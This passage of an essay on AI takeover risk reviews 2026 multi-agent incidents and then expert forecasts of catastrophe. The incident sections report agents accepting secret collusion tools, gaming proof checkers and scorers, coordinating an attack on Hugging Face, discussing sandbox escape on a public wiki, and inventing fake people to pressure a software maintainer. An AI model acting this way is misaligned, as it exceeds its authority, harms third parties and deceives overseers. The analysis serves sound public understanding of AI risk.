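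The two AIs in these shutdown experiments were colleagues, whereas *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested competitors. The study put twelve models into a bluffing game and a game about managing a shared resource, and offered them secret tools for collusion. Even when the offer described the tools as unfair and harmful to others, ten of the twelve models accepted both at least 98% of the time. Many acknowledged the unfairness as they accepted. A bluffing game encourages deception, and models that accepted the tools may not have used them. Still, the result suggests that competition alone will not make AIs turn down a secret deal.

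### Agents that objected

Some agents do object to misconduct without being asked. Davide Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind set 100 copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro to work on 71 unsolved math problems. The agents shared a library of results and could message one another. According to the technology site tbreak, one agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs, and within 27 minutes fake solutions had spread to all the remaining problems.

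Other agents then audited the fake proofs, warned their colleagues, refused to continue and filed complaints, but the cheating continued. These agents had no power to stop it, and skybrian notes on the forum Tildes that nobody was monitoring the complaint box.

This case study shows that copies of a single model can end up on opposite sides, which gives some support to the sceptics' view that a large group of AIs would not act as one. But the agents that objected changed nothing, because they depended on people who were not paying attention. The study also covers only one group of agents, so it cannot show how often agents would object.

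### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious incident of 2026 began with a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a program through a specific flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, intending to keep them isolated from one another. An estimated 30% to 40% of the programs could not be broken into in the required way, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

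METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents then found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

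The agents were trying to fool the program that would score their work. They divided up the research, and one agent gave out hundreds of assignments. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing but might help the others. On 11 July they began attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for data that might show how the scoring worked. About 700 agents took part. They got deep into the company's systems and copied some private records and code.

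The investigation gives the best evidence so far on whether agents restrain one another outside an experiment. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been using the message board for some hours quickly joined the attack. Many recognised that it went beyond their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found one agent that judged the attack malicious and refused to take part. In another case, an agent asked the group whether it could email a real researcher for data. A second agent vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the first obeyed.

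None of the agents alerted a person. The investigators found only three to six that considered it. Some of these thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it.

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. Activity had dropped sharply the day before, when a large share of the agents stopped running for reasons the investigators could not determine. OpenAI worked out what had happened only on 19 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen passwords, learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and realised that its own agents were the attackers.

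The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that in late May an OpenAI team saw models reaching the open internet, and that the evaluation continued despite an alert in June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents got into other organisations' systems.

The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They warn that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

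### Messages on an abandoned wiki

Between late May and early July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a nearly inactive German website for programmers, as a message board. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counts 18,000 messages under 3,700 names.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, calls the task web retrieval, but according to Ars Technica, OpenAI was probably testing the agents' hacking abilities. The agents traded answers and discussed how to get around their restrictions. When a volunteer moderator began deleting their pages, the agents made backup copies, according to a timeline by Willison.

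The known harm was small. The moderator had to clean up the site, and the shared answers made the test results worthless. It is more troubling that the public learned of the incident from outside researchers, who discovered the messages in late August, about two months after most of the activity had ended. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not disclosed the incident. OpenAI disputes that the agents' activity was hacking (*Incident 1668*, AI Incident Database). Within days of the first report, volunteers had found more sites that agents had used in the same way (*Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, Axios, 2026).

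### Fake identities in a British test

The third incident happened at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to solve a security challenge inside a simulated computer network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. It let the agents use the internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do.

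In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

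AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test computer on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut everything down within an hour. They have found no real-world harm, but they say that in several cases only an alert human prevented it.

The test made such behaviour more likely than ordinary use would. A mistake in some of the instructions led agents to think they could not solve the challenge within the rules, and AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone. AISI can't say whether the agent knew that the people it was deceiving were real. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. A government body found and published the behaviour, which counts against some commentators' suspicion, reported by the legal news service Out-Law, that it was a publicity stunt by the developers.

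### Loss of control or too much persistence?

Some researchers see these incidents as early signs that people could lose control of AIs as a group. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that agents that are safe individually may not be safe in a group, and that bad behaviour can spread among copies as they work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents, including agents that defied their users, escaped from tests or faked results.

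Others see agents that tried too hard to finish a task. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious. People stopped the worst of the attempts, the harm was limited, and no agent showed any wish to rule. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings, a fault that developers can correct.

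The evidence about motives mostly supports this second view. The investigators analysed 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face at its peak and found that 97 wanted information about the scoring program or access to it. The agents tried hard to deceive that program but rarely thought about hiding from people. They also showed poor judgement. They worked out the answers to their tasks within hours, then spent days trying to get past a check that OpenAI was not running, when they could have passed by submitting the answers.

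However, the argument for AI takeover does not depend on an AI wanting to rule. Bostrom argues that even a modest goal can lead an AI to seek resources. Of the same 100 agents, 66 showed a broader interest in gaining passwords or control of computers. The agents set out to pass a test and ended up breaking into another company's systems. So it is not very reassuring that they were only trying to complete a task, although, as Steckler points out, breaking into a company is still far from commanding an army.

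The incidents are weaker evidence about whether rival AIs would restrain one another. At OpenAI, nearly all the agents were copies of one model, worked for one company and could benefit from the same cheating. None had a reason to expose the others. An AI that belonged to a competitor, or whose own goals were threatened, might behave very differently. But the attack shows that copies can cooperate on a large scale without anyone planning it, and even sacrifice their own tasks for the group. This makes it easier to imagine thousands of copies acting as a single power.

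Security controls might have prevented much of this, but according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers doubt that these controls will be enough as agents improve. Developers could also make it easier for agents to object by telling every agent that reporting misconduct is part of its job and giving it a way to reach a person who will answer. OpenAI's agents apparently had neither the instruction nor a person to contact, and DeepMind's had a complaint box that nobody read.

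## What experts and forecasters believe, and how they reach their numbers

Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so a probability of AI takeover is someone's judgement of the evidence. Most survey questions are about whether AI will cause human extinction or kill a large share of the population, which could happen without a takeover. Very few are about whether one AI will take over the world.

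### Two older surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median estimate was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

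The wording of the question affected the answers. Another group was asked a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control future AI systems. This is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet this group's median answer was higher, at 10%. Depending on the wording, 41.2% to 51.4% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

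The choice of respondents matters even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the audience at a Harvard event was asked almost the same question beforehand, the mean answer was 50.5%. People who go to such events are probably more worried than most, and AI had also improved a lot since 2023.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting competitions. It rewarded participants for persuading one another as well as for accuracy. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%.

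Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On four AI tests, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and experts had assigned 24.6%. Superforecasters had put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%.

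The record is a reason to distrust forecasts that powerful AI is far away, but it doesn't show which group's estimate of extinction risk is closer to the truth. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about long-term risks than inaccurate ones. Both groups expected too much progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, and simply assuming that current trends would continue was at least as accurate as the typical participant's forecasts.

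### The 2026 panel

FRI now surveys a standing panel, LEAP, several times a year. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts (63 computer scientists, 57 industry staff, 60 economists and 97 people at policy think tanks), along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly all the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came in September 2026. That early success fits the tournament's pattern of underestimating AI, though one success doesn't refute a 60% forecast.

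*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the panel's most relevant survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The panel considered an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. In the "slow" scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the "rapid" scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. The table shows the median expert's answers.

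| Catastrophe happens by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Under rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause at 15% by 2100. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would first frighten governments into protecting people. The median expert put the chance of a smaller disaster by 2050 at 62%, counting any with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The panel most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from AI errors in critical infrastructure.

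The panel's 10% figure includes catastrophes in which nobody loses control of an AI and excludes a takeover that leaves most people alive, so it is not a probability of AI takeover. It also applies only if progress is rapid. Someone who thinks the rapid scenario is 20% likely and otherwise expects the slow one would put the overall probability at 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. The experts answered before the attack on Hugging Face in July and the mathematical results of September, and some might answer differently now.

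### Eight weeks of argument

In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people disagree about AI risk simply because they have never listened to the other side. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the study, which brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and members of the effective altruism movement had recommended the worried group. For eight weeks the participants read, wrote and argued online and in video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31.

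The sceptics' median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants said something other than the arguments had changed their minds. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse to a tiny population or economy, so an AI that took over and kept most people alive would not have counted.

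The two groups agreed about more than these numbers suggest. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, so the sceptics did not think general AI was too hard to build. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. They differed most on timing. The worried group's median estimate of when AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

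The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The sceptics also doubted that AIs would often develop goals that could lead to extinction, expected that killing everyone would remain difficult, and were more confident than the worried group that society would respond.

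FRI looked for questions that could be settled by 2030 and whose answers might narrow the disagreement between the groups. It calculated that one of the best would close only about 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between them. The sceptics were rarely moved by theoretical arguments but said that demonstrations would change their minds. For example, they would worry more if METR or a similar group found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The agents that escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face demonstrated part of this, so it would be useful to ask the same 22 people again.

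### Multiplying the steps

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) multiplies the probabilities of a series of premises to estimate the chance of a catastrophe by 2070, and is the best-known estimate made this way. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
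| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such AI without unintended power-seeking than to build a flawed version that people still want to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| This counts as an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

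In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. Both figures include takeovers by several AIs. If the 5% figure were right and half of all takeovers involved a single dominant AI, the chance of a takeover of that kind would be about 2.5%.

Sceptics like this method because it shows how quickly uncertainty compounds. Six steps that are each 60% likely all seem plausible, but the chance that all six happen is less than 5%. The sceptics in FRI's study distrusted arguments with many steps for a similar reason. One reader of the study replied that worried people need longer arguments because they predict a break with history, whereas sceptics can point out that nothing similar has happened before. Another answered that this explains why the arguments are long but doesn't make them more reliable, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong.

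Multiplying probabilities can also produce a badly wrong estimate. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%. Trump won the nomination, though a single surprise doesn't prove that the forecast was unreasonable. But a candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than he seemed at the start, so his chance at the sixth should be higher. Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

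The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is easy to control or hard to control. A takeover requires three steps, each with a 10% chance if control is easy and a 90% chance if it is hard. Before we know which is true, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying three of these gives 12.5%. The correct answer is

½ × 0.1³ + ½ × 0.9³ ≈ 36.5%

If the first step happens, that is strong evidence that control is hard, which makes the other steps more likely. Carlsmith's formula allows for this because he asks how likely each premise is if the earlier ones are true. But people find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises are true and then revise all their other beliefs to match.

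Another objection is that a chain describes only one route, while several routes may lead to the same end. The worried group in FRI's study applied the same method to survival, arguing that it "requires many things to go right". If safety depends on six things, each 90% likely given the others, the chance that all six go right is 53%. The estimate therefore depends partly on whether a forecaster lists the steps to disaster or the steps to safety. A careful forecaster would do both and try to explain any conflict between the results.

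Carlsmith's reviewers gave their own probabilities for his premises. David Thorstad's implied an overall probability of 0.00002%, and Nate Soares's implied more than 77%, nearly four million times as high. Setting out the steps helped readers see where the two disagreed, but it did not bring them closer to agreement. Readers can't use estimates this far apart to decide whether the argument is right.

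### A dominant country with a few people in charge

Torges (2026) estimates the danger from people who control AI in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, published in Forethought's newsletter in November. He gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future of civilisation, with nobody able to remove them, if superintelligence arrives this century and AI reliably does what its controllers intend. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that both conditions would hold would arrive at about 11.5%.

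Torges estimates a range for each of several routes and adds up the midpoints. The ranges come from his intuition and a simple model, whose inputs are also intuitive guesses. Routes in which a national leader takes part account for most of the total. In one of the two likeliest, which he puts at 2–10%, an autocratic country gets ahead of democratic ones in AI. In the other, the elected leader of a democracy teams up with a top AI company. Routes that involve only the head of a company add up to about 8%. He considers these less likely mainly because the company's own government can see it becoming too powerful and can stop it.

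Nearly all the routes depend on one country gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which Torges considers about 70% likely. Sceptics who expect a lasting balance between many powers have to reject this figure, and their reasons include how fast ideas spread and how long weapons take to build. If the chance is only 20%, his total falls from 23% to roughly 7%. But if Torges is right, most futures with superintelligence contain a dominant power even when every AI is obedient. An AI that secretly had its own goals and ran that country's armed forces would then have no rival able to stop it.

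A balance of power would not rule out every route to domination either. For example, the leaders of the most powerful states could make a deal with each other, much as rival AIs might make one at humanity's expense.

### Warnings from inside Anthropic

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then said he saw a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade. He added that the company was "trying its best", according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. FRI's panel gave far lower estimates. Even if AI progressed rapidly, its median expert saw a 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050.

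Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face as a "fanatically devoted collective". He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People will soon be able to check this forecast, but it covers what agents might be able to do, not the chance that AI will rule the world.

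Hubinger and Amodei know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't. They also chose to work at a company whose founders took AI risk seriously, and they have money and reputations at stake. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei proposed slowing the race while his company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agrees with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks why the industry should regulate itself. Their interest in the outcome is a reason to check their evidence, but it doesn't show that their warnings are false. A company that cared only about sales would also have some reason not to tell customers that its products might kill everyone.

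The technology journalist Carl Franzen (2026) argues in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it, and that people would have equally powerful, friendly AIs to help them fight back. He worries more about people using AI to harm one another. His first argument assumes that intelligence brings good values, which Bostrom rejects in his orthogonality thesis. His second depends on AIs taking humanity's side, but almost none of the agents in the Hugging Face attack did so.

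In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. Their best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but METR says nothing was removed and no conclusions changed.

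This supports sceptics who say that today's AI could not take over. But protection that comes from limited capabilities weakens as models improve, and METR thinks Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as before.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. A forecast of 10% therefore includes a guess about how people will respond to the danger, and perhaps to the forecast itself. If a frightening estimate leads governments to act and no disaster follows, the estimate may later look foolish even if it was reasonable at the time.

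### Which premises divide the two sides?

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose guests include many scientists and technology executives. They found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones about existential risk. They then paired each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one from a different speaker and traced the disagreements to their sources.

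| Kind of premise | Share of premises in the arguments | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| How causes lead to effects | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Most of the disagreement is about forecasts and causes, and the two sides seldom argue about whether extinction would be bad. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and people often leave their values unspoken, although the researchers tried to identify unstated premises. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no objection to 196. FRI's study used a different method and reached a similar conclusion about the disagreement.

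The most common pessimistic argument was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that left no place for people. Optimists mainly replied that nobody has a credible way to build superintelligence soon, and that AI would lack dangerous drives because people design it, while animals evolved to compete. Pessimists used slightly more premises per argument, averaging 5.85 across all the AI topics against 5.47 for optimists, so people who distrust long arguments have slightly more to object to in the pessimists' case.

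Koçak and colleagues compare two of the guests in detail. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, expects breakthroughs to spread so quickly that nobody keeps a decisive advantage. He thinks personal AI assistants will block manipulative AIs as spam filters block unwanted email. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that such control would require extremely complex software that never had a bug, and that people would get no second chance.

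Both men would regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world full of good AIs could recover from a serious failure. Researchers can answer the first question over time by measuring AI progress. The second is much harder to test, because people can safely study only failures small enough to recover from.
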